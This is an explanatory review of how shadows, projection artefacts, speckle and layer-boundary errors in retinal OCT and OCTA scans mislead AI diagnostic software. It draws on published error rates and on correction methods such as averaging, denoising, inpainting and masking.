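Anything in the eye that absorbs or scatters an OCT scanner's light weakens the signal from the tissue beneath it, because the light must pass the obstacle on its way in and again on its way out. If a blood vessel lets through half of the light in each direction, only a quarter of the normal signal returns from beneath it, so the B-scan shows a dark column below the vessel. Haemorrhages and hard exudates cast similar shadows, as do floaters, which are clumps drifting in the gel that fills the eye. The edge of the pupil can also block part of the beam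 and darken one side of the scan, an effect called vignetting. Anvari, Ashrafkhorasani and colleagues (2021), in *Artifacts in Optical Coherence Tomography Angiography*, list vignetting among the main causes of a weak signal. Small pupils and wide scans make vignetting worse.

Fluid looks dark because it is clear and reflects little light. Light still passes through it, so a pocket of fluid has a lower edge with visible tissue beneath, whereas a vessel's shadow usually continues to the bottom of the scan. This difference can be hard to see in a poor image or a distorted retina, where a piece of shadow between two bright layers may look like a pocket of fluid.

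OCTA has a related problem, because it needs enough signal to compare repeated scans. Random noise changes between scans, as blood flow does, so machines commonly blank out areas where the signal is too weak. A blanked area looks the same as one without blood flow. Ong, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Optical Coherence Tomography Angiography in Retinal Vascular Disorders*, warn that shadows can be mistaken for areas of nonperfusion in this way.

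Shadows are one of four sources of error in these scans.

| Source | Effect on the image | Possible false finding | Possible missed finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow artefact | Removes signal below an obstacle | Fluid on OCT, nonperfusion on OCTA | Fluid or abnormal vessels hidden in the dark area |
| Projection artefact | Copies flow from upper vessels into deeper layers | New vessels where there should be none | Deep nonperfusion covered by false flow |
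| Speckle noise | Adds bright and dark grain | Tiny pockets of fluid | Small or faint pockets lost in the grain |
| Wrong layer boundary | Assigns tissue to the wrong layer | Swelling, thinning, new vessels or lost flow | A real change that falls outside the measured layer |

### How common the four errors are

Shadows were the most common severe artefact in 406 OCTA images from diabetic retinopathy trials. According to *Optical coherence tomography angiography in diabetic retinopathy*, they affected 26.9% of images, compared with 20.9% for poor focus and 16.0% for eye movement. In geographic atrophy, by contrast, the wasted tissue lets through more light than usual, so the large vessels of the choroid, the layer beneath the retina, can show up clearly enough to resemble new vessel growth.

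Projection artefacts arise because light that has passed through a vessel flickers as the blood cells move. When a bright, deeper layer reflects this light, the machine detects the flicker at that depth and draws a copy of the vessel there. In the outer retina, which normally has no vessels, the copy can be mistaken for the abnormal growth of wet AMD. Most machines are now designed to subtract these copies, and Ong, Wong and colleagues consider the problem largely solved. Anvari and colleagues are less confident, citing evidence that false flow can remain around hard exudates and displaced pigment, and noting that subtraction can erase real vessels beneath surface ones. In the studies they list, the share of images with projection artefacts ranges from 0% to 100%, so the figure must depend heavily on the machine, the layer examined and how artefacts are defined.

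Speckle arises because many tiny structures within one pixel reflect the beam, and their light waves reinforce or cancel each other. In a single scan of uniform tissue, the standard model of speckle predicts that about one grain in ten will be less than a tenth as bright as the average. A cluster of dark grains can look like a small cyst, and speckle can also blur the edge of a real cyst.

Software draws layer boundaries using brightness, texture and continuity. *Optical coherence tomography angiography* explains that these cues rarely work well where disease has disrupted the layers. One study cited by Anvari and colleagues found boundary errors in 33% of healthy eyes and 100% of diabetic eyes. If the software draws a boundary too deep, a map of the outer retina may include choroidal vessels that look like new vessels.

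Boundary errors also distort thickness measurements. *Reliability and reproducibility of spectral and time domain optical coherence tomography images* reports errors in 66% of Spectralis scans, 14% of Cirrus scans and 6.5% of Stratus scans from patients with AMD. These figures do not rank the machines reliably, because an earlier study cited in the paper found errors in 62.5% of Stratus scans of wet AMD, and researchers had no standard definition of an error. The scanner gives a thickness even when the boundary is wrong. In Ophthalmology Times' *Should we always trust the OCT?* (2021), the ophthalmologist Joel Schuman links this to "red disease", in which a faulty scan causes the report to mark a measurement in red as abnormal.

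### Lookalikes in fundus photographs

Software cannot determine from a flat photograph whether a spot lies in the retina or in front of it. Dust on the lens can resemble a small haemorrhage, as can a short piece of vessel whose ends are out of view. Reflections from the retina's surface can resemble hard exudates.

One of the few counts of such errors comes from the Italian study *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*. The software flagged 161 patients in whom the ophthalmologist found no DR. The ophthalmologist noted image artefacts in 22 of them and normal light reflexes in 17. The patients with reflexes had a median age of 33, and young retinas tend to be shinier. Another 35 had a different finding that might itself need attention, such as a membrane on the retina. For 81 patients, the ophthalmologist recorded no explanation. Artefacts and reflexes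 account for about a quarter of the false positives, or nearly half if the unexplained ones had the same mix of causes. These explanations are partly guesswork, because the software does not show what triggered its result.

In *Comparative Analysis of AI and Ophthalmologist Grading in Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, Aduriz-Lorenzo, Rajagopal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 images that DRISTi had wrongly flagged as moderate or worse DR. They used a newer version of the software than the London comparison did. An ophthalmologist had graded 23 of the images as mild DR and 18 as no DR. In the 18 images without DR, the software had probably mistaken artefacts, clumps of pigment or a strongly patterned background for haemorrhages. In a separate case, it mistook a reflection from the nerve fibre layer for macular oedema. Staff of DRISTi's maker co-wrote the study, which excluded blurred, dark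 and incomplete photographs, so artefacts may cause a larger share of errors in ordinary clinics.

Reflections also caused errors in software that reads ultra-widefield photographs, which show much more of the retina than standard ones. In *Development and evaluation of a deep learning system*, more than half of the false reports of hard exudates and drusen (yellowish deposits beneath the retina) came from white dots or surface reflections. Before the developers added a step to remove artefacts, most of the missed lesions were hidden by artefacts or by cloudiness in the eye. The share of false alarms caused by vessel fragments is unknown because none of these three studies counted them separately.

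Some apparent false positives turn out to be real disease. In *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence*, an ophthalmologist re-examined 328 cases in which a general practitioner had rejected the software's advice to refer, and decided that 306 (93%) needed referral. The researchers had picked cases that the practitioners had graded as mild diabetic retinopathy, so this percentage does not apply to false positives in general. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, two clinicians reviewed confident false positives and found false alarms in some eyes with floating material, and what they took to be real microaneurysms in others.

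### A fluid detector tested on 15,482 scans

In *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence-based Detector of Sub- and Intra-Retinal Fluid* (2022), Habra, Gallardo and colleagues tested a CE-marked product from the Swiss company RetinAI, which employed one of the authors. They used 15,482 OCT volumes recorded at the University Hospital of Bern between 2013 and 2021, 3,981 from patients with wet AMD and 11,501 from patients with DME. Two graders independently recorded whether each volume contained intraretinal or subretinal fluid, and a senior grader settled disagreements. The team kept poor-quality scans unless the graders could not assess them.

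The detector estimates the probability that each B-scan contains fluid. The researchers used the highest of the 49 probabilities as the score for the whole volume, so one shadow mistaken for fluid on a single B-scan could make the volume positive. If each fluid-free B-scan had a 0.26% chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, the detector would flag about 12% of fluid-free volumes. Real shadows often cross several neighbouring B-scans, so the 12% figure is only a rough guide.

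The published counts for intraretinal fluid are as follows.

| Intraretinal fluid | Wet AMD | DME |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.946 | 0.985 |
| Fluid-free volumes wrongly flagged | 295 of 2,500 (11.8%) | 60 of 1,260 (4.8%) |
| False positives as a share of all volumes | 8.2% | 0.5% |
| Volumes with fluid that the detector missed | 180 of 1,110 (16.2%) | 736 of 10,239 (7.2%) |
| Positive results that were false | 24% | 0.6% |

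Habra and colleagues report false positive rates of 8.18% for AMD and 0.52% for DME. Both are shares of all volumes, including those with fluid, in which a false positive was impossible. Since almost nine in ten DME volumes contained intraretinal fluid, the DME figure was bound to be small. Among fluid-free volumes, the rate in AMD was about two and a half times the rate in DME, compared with about sixteen times when all volumes are counted.

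To find the causes, the researchers inspected a random 15% of the errors by hand, which would be about 44 of the 295 false positives in AMD. Some false reports of intraretinal fluid came from shadows beneath bright opacities, and others from dark, low-contrast images of badly distorted retinas. False reports of subretinal fluid occurred mostly where the retina was both distorted and shadowed. The paper gives examples of these causes but does not count them, so the 8.18% cannot be read as the rate of errors due to shadows. The detector also did not reliably distinguish intraretinal fluid from small cysts left by degeneration. Most of the intraretinal fluid it missed was in small dark areas in poor-quality images.

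The researchers chose a separate threshold for each disease and type of fluid after seeing the results. A volume that scored 0.96 for intraretinal fluid would count as positive in a patient with AMD and negative in one with DME. The thresholds for subretinal fluid were further apart, at 0.95 for AMD (0.966 elsewhere in the paper) and 0.68 for DME. Choosing thresholds on the test scans makes accuracy look better than it would be on new scans. The study also doesn't show which threshold a clinic should use for a patient with both diseases, because it assigned only one disease to each scan.

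Another fluid tool showed a similar gap between the diseases. Hasan, Gadari and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Automated Detection, Segmentation, and Quantification of Retinal Fluid*, measured its specificity for intraretinal fluid on individual B-scans as 83.0% in wet AMD and 97.3% in DME. They excluded scans with low quality scores, so poor images are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Wet AMD often lifts and scars the retina, which may make its dark areas harder to interpret. The comparison is small, with 31 eyes in one group and 25 in the other.

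### Newer studies that sort errors by cause

*Dual site external validation of artificial intelligence-enabled treatment monitoring* (Hogg, Talks and colleagues, 2025) examined errors in a task closer to everyday treatment, using 521 pairs of scans from consecutive visits by patients with wet AMD in Newcastle and at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The software measured fluid at each visit, and the researchers classed the disease as active if intraretinal fluid had increased by more than 1 nanolitre or subretinal fluid by more than 2 nanolitres. A reading centre provided the reference standard.

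An ophthalmologist then reviewed the 57 pairs that the software had got wrong and routine care had got right. In 18 of the 37 pairs from Newcastle, the software had outlined fluid where there obviously could not be any. All 18 included at least one B-scan that was cropped, dark or grainy. The 20 errors from Moorfields were subtler. On poorer B-scans, the software varied in how much of a thickened retina it labelled as fluid, so the fluid volume seemed to change between visits when it had not.

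A false patch about 90 micrometres high and wide on one B-scan is enough to reach a nanolitre if neighbouring B-scans are 120 micrometres apart, as in the Bern scans. The shadow of a large retinal vessel can be that wide. The Newcastle scans had 25 B-scans, but the software needed 49, so the researchers duplicated 24 of them. A false patch on a duplicated B-scan could therefore count twice.

In *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD*, Rothaus, Grün and colleagues (2026) compared the software's advice to inject or wait with expert judgement in 429 examinations. They attributed 12 disagreements to poor image quality and 27 to the software misjudging fluid or other features, mostly by underestimating them. In one case of overestimation, the software mistook a partial hole in the macula for intraretinal fluid.

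The researchers also calculated accuracy without 19 examinations that had poor images or needed information the software lacked. This raised accuracy from 88.6% to 92.9%, but the published counts show that all 19 were errors. Poor images that the software had read correctly stayed in the calculation, so the higher figure does not show how the software would perform if a clinic rejected every poor scan. None of these studies compares how often an artefact appears in the software's errors with how often it appears in scans read correctly, which researchers would need to know to estimate the risk from that artefact.

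### What a false finding costs the patient

In screening, a false finding usually leads to an unnecessary appointment, which means a journey and some worry for the patient and takes up a slot that someone with severe disease may need. The Italian software flagged 52% of patients with type 1 diabetes, compared with 24% of those with type 2. Reflections from the retina in young eyes may explain part of the difference.

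In wet AMD, a false report of new fluid can lead to unnecessary injections into the eye, because many doctors lengthen the interval between injections while the retina stays dry and shorten it when fluid returns. A patient who stays at eight weeks instead of moving to twelve gets about two extra injections a year. At the list price of around £800 per dose that Hogg and colleagues give, the drug alone would cost roughly £1,700 more a year. Each injection also carries a small risk of serious infection.

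The software in that study wrongly classified the disease as active in 84 pairs of scans. Even so, 57.8% of its "active" classifications were right, compared with 41.5% in routine care, so artefacts do not necessarily make software worse than current practice. The study used stored scans and nobody was treated based on the software's output, so it did not measure harm to patients.

Small errors in thickness measurements matter most near a treatment cut-off. In *Impact of manual correction over automated segmentation*, automatic and hand-corrected measurements of central thickness differed by 9.8 micrometres on average, with a standard deviation of 15.0. A difference of this size is unimportant in most eyes, but it could move a DME patient's measurement across the 400-micrometre threshold for starting one anti-VEGF drug under England's guidance.

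A false finding can also be recorded as disease progression. A floater may cast a shadow at one visit and drift away before the next, so an area of the retina seems to lose blood flow and then regain it. Anvari and colleagues cite a study in which artefacts made OCTA measurements of vessel density unreliable in 74% of eyes with retinal disease and 54.7% of normal eyes.

Artefacts can hide real worsening too. Suppose a shadow adds 3 nanolitres of false fluid at the first visit but none at the second, while the real fluid grows by 2 nanolitres between visits. The software would report a fall of 1 nanolitre, and the doctor might postpone an injection that the patient needs.

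## How software separates shadows and noise from disease

Software cannot recover a signal that the scanner never recorded, so the best time to deal with shadows and noise is during the scan. Afterward, software can clean the image before analysis, give the detection model extra information, or discard doubtful areas from the model's results. Most systems combine several of these steps.

### Taking a better scan

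The simplest way to reduce noise is to scan the same place several times and average the results. Vessels and tissue layers appear in every scan, while random noise varies, so averaging N scans cuts the noise by a factor of √N, or about three for ten scans. Averaging is less effective against speckle, because the speckle pattern repeats if the beam returns to exactly the same spot. It smooths speckle only when small movements shift the beam between scans.

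Averaging also takes time. For *Enhanced Visualization of Retinal Microvasculature in Optical Coherence Tomography Angiography Imaging* (2020), Kadomoto, Uji and colleagues scanned 112 eyes of patients with retinal disease ten times each. A single OCTA image took 17 seconds, while an average of ten took 285 seconds. Two ophthalmologists preferred the averaged images, but a calculated measure of contrast did not differ significantly between averaged and single images. Kadomoto and colleagues suggest that the software could not line up the ten scans properly because patients with damaged retinas had trouble keeping their eyes still. Averaging may therefore help least in these patients, who most need clearer images.

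Averaging repeated scans does not remove vessel shadows, because the vessel blocks the light in every scan. Light of a longer wavelength weakens the shadows because it penetrates tissue better. Many OCT machines use light at about 840 nanometres, but swept-source machines, which tune a laser rapidly through a range of wavelengths, typically work at around 1,050 nanometres. According to *A practical guide to optical coherence tomography angiography interpretation*, swept-source machines can image tissue beneath haemorrhages and drusen, although some signal is still lost. Hormel and colleagues note in their review of OCTA that the laser keeps these machines relatively expensive.

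The iris can block a scanner's beam at any wavelength. The beam swings about a pivot point that should lie in the pupil. If the machine is too close to the eye or too far from it, the beam also moves sideways across the pupil and hits the iris at wide angles. De Pretto, Moult and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling for Artifacts in Widefield Optical Coherence Tomography Angiography Measurements*, consider this blockage, called vignetting, to be usually the main cause of weak signal in scans 12 millimetres wide. When the pupil is dilated, vignetting mostly results from poor alignment, which the operator can correct before scanning again.

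### Denoising and false vessels

A neural network can imitate averaging without the extra scans. Kadomoto and colleagues tested one such program, Canon's Intelligent Denoise, on the same 112 eyes. It had learned to make a single OCTA image resemble an averaged one by training on pairs of the two from 742 people. Scanning and denoising together took 22 seconds.

The ophthalmologists rated the denoised images more highly than the averaged ones. They then compared the two closely, using the averaged image as the reference, and found that the denoised image had added capillaries in five eyes and left some out in six. One eye had both errors, so 10 of 112 eyes (8.9%) were affected. The false capillaries came from clusters of bright dots that the network had turned into lines. Capillaries disappeared where cloudiness in the eye had weakened the signal.

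With only 112 eyes, the true rate is plausibly between about 5% and 16%. It may be higher in ordinary clinics, because the study excluded eyes with a weak signal or significant cloudiness. But some of the averaged images were probably imperfect too, so a few of the apparent errors may have been real vessels that averaging had blurred.

Both kinds of error affect measurements of nonperfusion. A false vessel can hide a real gap in the blood supply, and erasing a real vessel can make a gap appear where there is none. Average vessel density across the 112 eyes did not change significantly after denoising, which shows how an average can hide errors in individual patients. Denoising did reduce the total measured length of the vessels and increase their measured width. If a clinic compared a raw scan from one visit with a denoised scan from the next, it could record a change caused by the processing.

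Other denoisers may be safer. *Deep Learning in Optical Coherence Tomography Angiography* (Yang, Ran and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that sharpens low-resolution OCTA images. The network's developers concluded that it created no false flow at realistic noise levels. Hormel and colleagues' review contrasts such networks with older "vesselness" filters, which emphasise anything shaped like a tube and can make noise look like vessels. Denoisers can therefore avoid creating false vessels, but a clear image is not evidence that they have done so.

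Faint capillaries and speckle are both small and dim, so a program that keeps more of the capillaries tends to keep more of the speckle. In *SVS-net*, Lee and Yeung (2021) report that a scanner's built-in software counted speckle inside large nonperfusion areas as vessels. To avoid this, they trained a network on 30 OCTA images and tested it on 30 others. It found 75.5% of the vessel pixels that experts had marked, compared with 64.6% for a standard network called U-Net++. But 18.3% of the pixels it labelled as vessel were wrong, compared with 12.5% for U-Net++.

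### Removing projected vessels

Projection artefacts in OCTA need a different correction, because they copy the pattern of a real vessel into deeper layers. According to Hormel and colleagues' review, early software worked on flat maps of each layer and removed too much from the deeper ones. Newer methods process the whole volume and account for how false flow fades with distance from the vessel that causes it. If the signal at some depth is stronger than a faded copy should be, the software can keep it as real flow.

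This approach is called projection-resolved OCTA. Without it, projections blur the retina's separate layers of vessels together. Hwang, Miao and colleagues (2016) applied it to healthy eyes and eyes with diabetic retinopathy in *Visualization of 3 distinct retinal plexuses by projection-resolved optical coherence tomography angiography*. Several of the networks described below take corrected scans as input, so any error in the correction carries over into their results.

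### Filling in shadowed tissue

Software can correct a shadow by brightening it. For each pixel in a B-scan, it divides the brightness by twice the sum of that pixel and all those below it in the same column. If a vessel cuts the returning light to a quarter, the brightness and the sum both fall to a quarter, so the result stays the same. The method works less well in a very dark shadow, where noise makes up much of what the scanner recorded.

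In *Eliminating Shadow Artifacts in OCT via Generative Inpainting Networks*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019) found that this correction removed most vessel shadows from Zeiss and Heidelberg images but left those in images from a Topcon scanner largely unchanged. They therefore tried inpainting, which replaces the shadowed areas with generated images of tissue.

One method for measuring vessels in the choroid first finds the shadows cast by retinal vessels. It uses the retinal pigment epithelium, a thin layer between the retina and the choroid. This layer has no vessels of its own, so any dark, vessel-shaped line there must be a shadow. One network then continues the outlines of the choroidal vessels across each shadowed gap, and a second fills in the texture. Each was trained against another network that learned to distinguish generated images from real ones.

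The researchers used scans of 68 eyes from 34 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 30. They could not know what lay beneath the real shadows, so they drew artificial ones and measured how well the network restored the covered tissue. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the network scored 0.946, compared with 0.931 for a conventional filling method. The researchers had already removed the real shadows from these images, so some of the "true" tissue in the comparison was itself generated.

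Zhang and colleagues also checked whether inpainting improved measurements of vessel density. In the original images, density was too high because the software counted shadows as choroidal vessels. The researchers took the density measured outside the shadowed areas as the correct value. Inpainting brought the density close to that value, but excluding the shadows gave the value directly, without generating any tissue.

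The method relies on choroidal vessels being wider than the shadows that cross them, so the visible parts on each side of a shadow give a good indication of what lies between. Retinal capillaries and small cysts can be narrower than a large vessel's shadow and lie entirely within it. Zhang and colleagues warn that the network could invent vessels in these finer layers. The method also may not work when disease distorts the retinal pigment epithelium, as drusen and wet AMD do, because the software can no longer find the shadows reliably.

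### Flow data in a fluid detector

Software can also use blood flow to help decide whether a dark area is fluid. *Automated Segmentation of Retinal Fluid Volumes* (Guo, Hormel and colleagues, 2020) describes ReF-Net, a network that outlines fluid in DME from OCT and OCTA together. Both images come from the same scan, so they match pixel for pixel and the patient does not need a second scan.

Flow data helps because fluid contains no blood vessels, so a dark pixel with a genuine flow signal cannot be fluid. A pixel without flow is less informative because it may be fluid, tissue between capillaries, or tissue in a deep shadow that also hides the flow signal.

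ReF-Net first blends the two images into one:

I = (1 − β) × OCT + β × OCTA

The number β sets the share of flow data, from 0 for OCT alone to 1 for OCTA alone. The table shows hypothetical pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Pixel | OCT | OCTA | Blend at β = 0.20 | Blend at β = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid | 10 | 0 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Dark tissue with a capillary | 10 | 50 | 18 | 28 |
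| Normal tissue between capillaries | 40 | 0 | 32 | 22 |
| Deep shadow | 10 | 0 | 8 | 5.5 |

On OCT alone, the fluid and the dark tissue with a capillary look the same, but blending gives them different values. Raising β also reduces the difference between fluid and normal tissue without flow, from 30 on OCT alone to 24 and then 16.5. The deep shadow has the same value as the fluid at every β, so the network must use shape and surroundings to distinguish them.

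Guo and colleagues used scans from 51 people, 45 of whom had retinal oedema. Three graders outlined the fluid, and their majority vote determined each pixel's label. The researchers trained the network on 40 eyes and tested it on the other 11, nine of which had diabetic macular oedema (DME). They tried 12 values of β and scored each version with F1, also called the Dice coefficient.

| Share of flow data (β) | F1 | p-value compared with OCT alone |
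|---|---|---|
| 0 (OCT alone) | 0.864 | – |
| 0.10 | 0.875 | 0.28 |
| 0.20 | 0.892 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 0.868 | 0.61 |
| 0.30 | 0.860 | 0.53 |
| 0.45 | 0.797 | 0.004 |
| 0.60 | 0.760 | 0.003 |

The best version, at β = 0.20, scored 0.028 higher than OCT alone. With 11 eyes, that gain could be due to chance, and the p-value of 0.07 is not corrected for picking the best of 12 attempts. The score also drops by 0.024 between β = 0.20 and β = 0.25, almost as much as the whole gain. Such a small change in the blend should not matter that much, so some of the variation probably comes from training a new network each time. The evidence that too much flow data does harm is stronger, since F1 at β = 0.45 was clearly lower than with OCT alone.

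At β = 0.20, ReF-Net's fluid volumes differed from the graders' by 8.7% on average. In one eye with known DME, the central retina was too thin to meet the usual definition of the disease, yet ReF-Net found 0.044 cubic millimetres (44 nanolitres) of fluid. An 8.7% error on that volume would be about 4 nanolitres. That is accurate enough to show that fluid is present, but it may be too coarse for tracking small changes, since the Newcastle and Moorfields study counted wet AMD as active after an increase of only 1 or 2 nanolitres.

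Guo and colleagues write in their abstract that ReF-Net has "strong robustness to shadow artifacts". They support this with three example scans, one with shadows from large vessels, one with a floater's shadow and one with vignetting. In all three, the network's outlines resemble the graders'. They suggest that the network uses the geometry of the fluid as well as its darkness, which is plausible. But three chosen examples cannot show how often the network mistakes a shadow for fluid. All three also come from the version with flow data, so they do not show whether that data helped with shadows.

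### Networks that label nonperfusion and shadow separately

A flow map alone cannot distinguish a shadow from a nonperfusion area, but the OCT image from the same scan can help.

| Area | OCT signal | Flow signal |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy retina | Normal | Present |
| Nonperfusion area | Normal | Absent |
| Shadow | Weak | Absent |

Calling a patch without flow a shadow whenever its OCT brightness falls below a fixed limit does not work well, because brightness varies between people, scanning sessions and parts of the same eye. Guo, Hormel and colleagues (2021) explain this problem in *Quantification of Nonperfusion Area in Montaged Widefield OCT Angiography Using Deep Learning*. Near the centre of the macula, the retina is thin and often reflects little light, so healthy tissue there can look like a shadow.

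Earlier software looked for shadows using several hand-chosen measurements. *Directional analysis of intensity changes for determining the existence of cyst* describes a shadow detector that used local brightness, variation in that brightness, vessel density and flow strength. A classifier trained on labelled examples combined the four measurements.

Guo and colleagues instead gave a neural network whole images: a flow map, an OCT brightness map and a map of retinal thickness. The thickness map can help the network recognise places that are dark because the retina is thin. Three graders had marked nonperfusion and shadow as separate classes, and the network learned to separate them too. A patent filing with a similar design, *Detecting avascular and signal reduction areas in retinas using neural networks*, describes blurring the brightness map first. Blurring makes sense because shadows are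 usually much larger than the grain in the image.

The 2021 network analysed three neighbouring scans, which together covered an area 17 millimetres wide. The researchers tested it on 978 scans from 163 people by cross-validation. They divided the data into five groups, trained the network on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every group. No eye was in both the training and test data in the same round, but all the scans came from one hospital and one model of scanner.

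For nonperfusion, the network's F1 was 0.82 in the macula and 0.78 on either side of it. Guo and colleagues report agreement between graders as intersection over union (J), the number of pixels both graders marked divided by the number at least one of them marked. Because F1 = 2J / (1 + J), the graders' average J of 0.75 in the macula corresponds to an F1 of about 0.86, and their averages on either side correspond to about 0.80. The network therefore agreed with the graders' majority view almost as well as the graders agreed with each other, and a much higher score would be hard to interpret.

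These scores measure how well the network outlined nonperfusion. F1 falls when the network labels a shadow as nonperfusion, but also when it slightly misplaces a border, so it does not show how often the network confuses shadows with nonperfusion. In a more direct test on healthy eyes, the share of retina that the network correctly left unmarked did not depend on signal strength, so it did not report more false nonperfusion on weaker scans.

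### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Hormel, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Rules-Based Approach for Segmenting NonPerfusion Area*, took a related network trained only on scans from Oregon Health and Science University and tested it on scans from other clinics. The test used scans of people with diabetes from 20 American sites and new scans of healthy volunteers from Oregon, 375 people in all. They compared the network with an older program that finds nonperfusion by measuring the distance to the nearest vessel.

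One grader, who did not know what the two programs had marked, outlined nonperfusion in 50 scans. In the combined inner retina, the network found 91% of the area the grader had marked, while the older program found 48%. But 22% of the area the network marked fell outside the grader's outlines, compared with almost none for the older program. The network had the higher F1, 0.83 against 0.64, because it missed much less nonperfusion. A doctor whose main concern is false nonperfusion might still prefer the older program.

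Many of the network's extra patches were small, and some may be real. Hormel and colleagues point out that they had no tissue samples to show whether the grader or the software was right. They also excluded scans with strong artefacts, obvious blur or a weak signal, so the comparison does not show how the network handles the worst shadows.

*Automated Nonperfusion Quantification in Diabetic Retinopathy on Ultra-Widefield Swept-Source OCT Angiography* (Loh, Sia and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to single scans as large as 29 by 24 millimetres, where eyelashes, floaters and blur affect more of the image. The network has one branch for the flow map and another for the OCT map, and combines them at several stages. It labels nonperfusion, shadow and a third class called "nongradable", for areas where the image is out of focus or the software has drawn the layer boundaries wrongly. These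 areas need their own class because the OCT map there may not be dark, so the test for shadows would miss them.

| Study | Scans | F1 for nonperfusion | Test method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, 2021 | 6 × 6 mm, three per eye | 0.82 macula, 0.78 either side | Cross-validation, one hospital |
| Hormel and colleagues, 2025 | 3 × 3 mm | 0.79–0.86, depending on retinal layer | Separate scans from other clinics, same scanner model |
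| Loh and colleagues, 2026 | 6 × 6, 12 × 12 and 29 × 24 mm | 0.82, 0.84 and 0.83 | Cross-validation, one hospital |

These scores can't be used to rank the networks, because the scans, patients and graders differed. Loh and colleagues also compared the total nonperfusion area with an expert's measurement and found almost perfect agreement, with correlations of 0.979 to 0.999. The totals can agree this closely even when F1 is about 0.83. For example, if the network and the expert each mark 100 pixels but only 83 of those pixels are the same, F1 is 0.83 and the totals are identical. The network may therefore be better at measuring how much of the retina lacks blood flow than at showing exactly where.

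The Singapore team recruited its 122 patients prospectively, between November 2024 and September 2025, but trained and tested the network on those same patients' scans, again by cross-validation. It excluded people with significant cataracts or dense bleeding in the eye, and images in which poor-quality areas covered more than a third of the field. Neither this study nor Hormel and colleagues' study, although the latter used scans from many clinics, tested what happened when doctors used the results.

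In 2023, Yang and colleagues judged that almost all neural networks for OCTA were still at the "proof-of-concept" stage and had not been evaluated in real-world settings. The newer studies cover more clinics and larger scans. In a prospective clinical test, researchers would have to finalize the software beforehand, run it on every patient who came for a scan, including those with cataracts, and record whether its results changed treatment.

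### Masking areas with too little signal

Once software has identified a shadow, it can leave that area out of the measurement. De Pretto and colleagues showed the effect of excluding artefacts in a 68-year-old with mild diabetic retinopathy. On the uncorrected flow map, 22% of the retina seemed to lack blood flow. After they excluded the artefacts by hand, the figure fell to 13%.

The calculation removes the artefacts from both parts of the fraction:

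Corrected share = (area without flow − artefacts that look like it) / (whole field − all artefacts)

If all the artefacts in this eye looked like nonperfusion, the published percentages imply that they covered about 10% of the field. Nonperfusion would then cover about 12% of the whole field, or roughly 13% of the 90% that was free of artefacts.

The corrected figure of 13% is an estimate for the measured area, and it applies to the whole field only if the masked parts resemble the rest. If all of the masked retina had blood flow, the true share of the field without it would be about 12%. If none of the masked retina did, the share would be 22%. The true figure may well be above 13%, because vignetting mainly darkens the edges of a scan, and much of the nonperfusion in diabetic retinopathy lies towards the edges.

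A mask also complicates comparisons over time. If a floater covers one area at the first visit and a different area at the second, the two percentages come from different parts of the retina. Software can avoid this by comparing only the areas that were visible both times, although this leaves less of the retina to compare.

Masking the flawed parts of a scan makes the rest usable. Rejecting every imperfect scan would be simpler but impractical. *Artifacts and artifact removal in optical coherence tomographic angiography* cites a study that found artefacts in 97% of OCTA images.

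### Checking neighbouring B-scans

A real pocket of fluid or area of nonperfusion should usually appear on several neighbouring B-scans, while a random cluster of dark speckle usually appears on only one. Software can therefore discard findings that appear on a single B-scan, but the reliability of this check depends on how closely the B-scans are spaced. The scans that ReF-Net analysed had B-scans about 10 micrometres apart, so a pocket of fluid 90 micrometres wide would cross about nine of them. In the Bern scans described earlier, the B-scans were 120 micrometres apart, so the same pocket would appear on one at most and the check would discard real fluid.

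Vessel shadows pass this check, because a vessel also crosses many B-scans. They are easier to recognise from above, where the dark area follows the line of a vessel. De Pretto and colleagues therefore recommend marking suspicious areas on the maps seen from above, then examining the B-scans that pass through them. Anvari and colleagues likewise advise doctors who suspect a loss of flow beneath the retina to look at the OCT map and B-scans alongside the flow map.

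If the cause is a wrong layer boundary, someone can correct it by hand. Ong, Wong and colleagues describe this as slow, skilled work, but note that some tools let a person correct a few B-scans and apply the change to the whole volume. This is much quicker than correcting hundreds one at a time.

Software can also remove small false findings by setting a minimum size. Loh and colleagues used healthy eyes to measure how large a normal gap between capillaries could look, and did not count smaller patches as nonperfusion. The limit was 0.038 square millimetres in their smallest scans and 0.25 square millimetres in their largest, so a real patch of 0.1 square millimetres would count in the smallest scans but not in the largest.

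### Invented tissue or missing measurements

Masking a shadow is usually safer for diagnosis than filling it in. Masking leaves a gap, so a doctor can see that part of the retina is missing from the image and order another scan. If a neural network fills in the shadow, neither the doctor nor software that analyzes the image can distinguish capillaries the network generated from those the scanner recorded. The software may then report healthy blood flow in an area that the scanner never measured.

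Filling in a shadowed area is easier to justify when the result does not depend on fine detail. If a layer boundary is clearly visible on both sides of a narrow shadow, it probably continues through the shadow, and drawing it in can prevent an error in measuring thickness. But one cannot tell from the tissue on either side whether the shadow contains a small pocket of fluid.

A second scan can sometimes fill the gap with real data from the patient's own retina. Loh and colleagues mention a method that reconstructs shadowed parts of a large scan from smaller scans of the same eye. This takes more time and does not correct blur. It works only if the second scan reaches the area that the first one missed. That is possible when a drifting floater or a badly aligned beam caused the shadow, but a retinal vessel will usually cast its shadow in the same place again.

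## Thresholds, uncertainty flags and a second test

Even a clean image can produce a score that falls between clear disease and clear health. The manufacturer has to set the threshold between them, and a screening service can refer doubtful cases to a specialist or give those patients a different kind of scan.

### Choosing an operating threshold

Suppose a classifier scores the photographs of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have referable DR. The table shows invented results at three thresholds.

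| Threshold | Cases found | Cases missed | False referrals | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97 | 3 | 270 | 97% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 75 | 25 | 27 | 75% | 97% |

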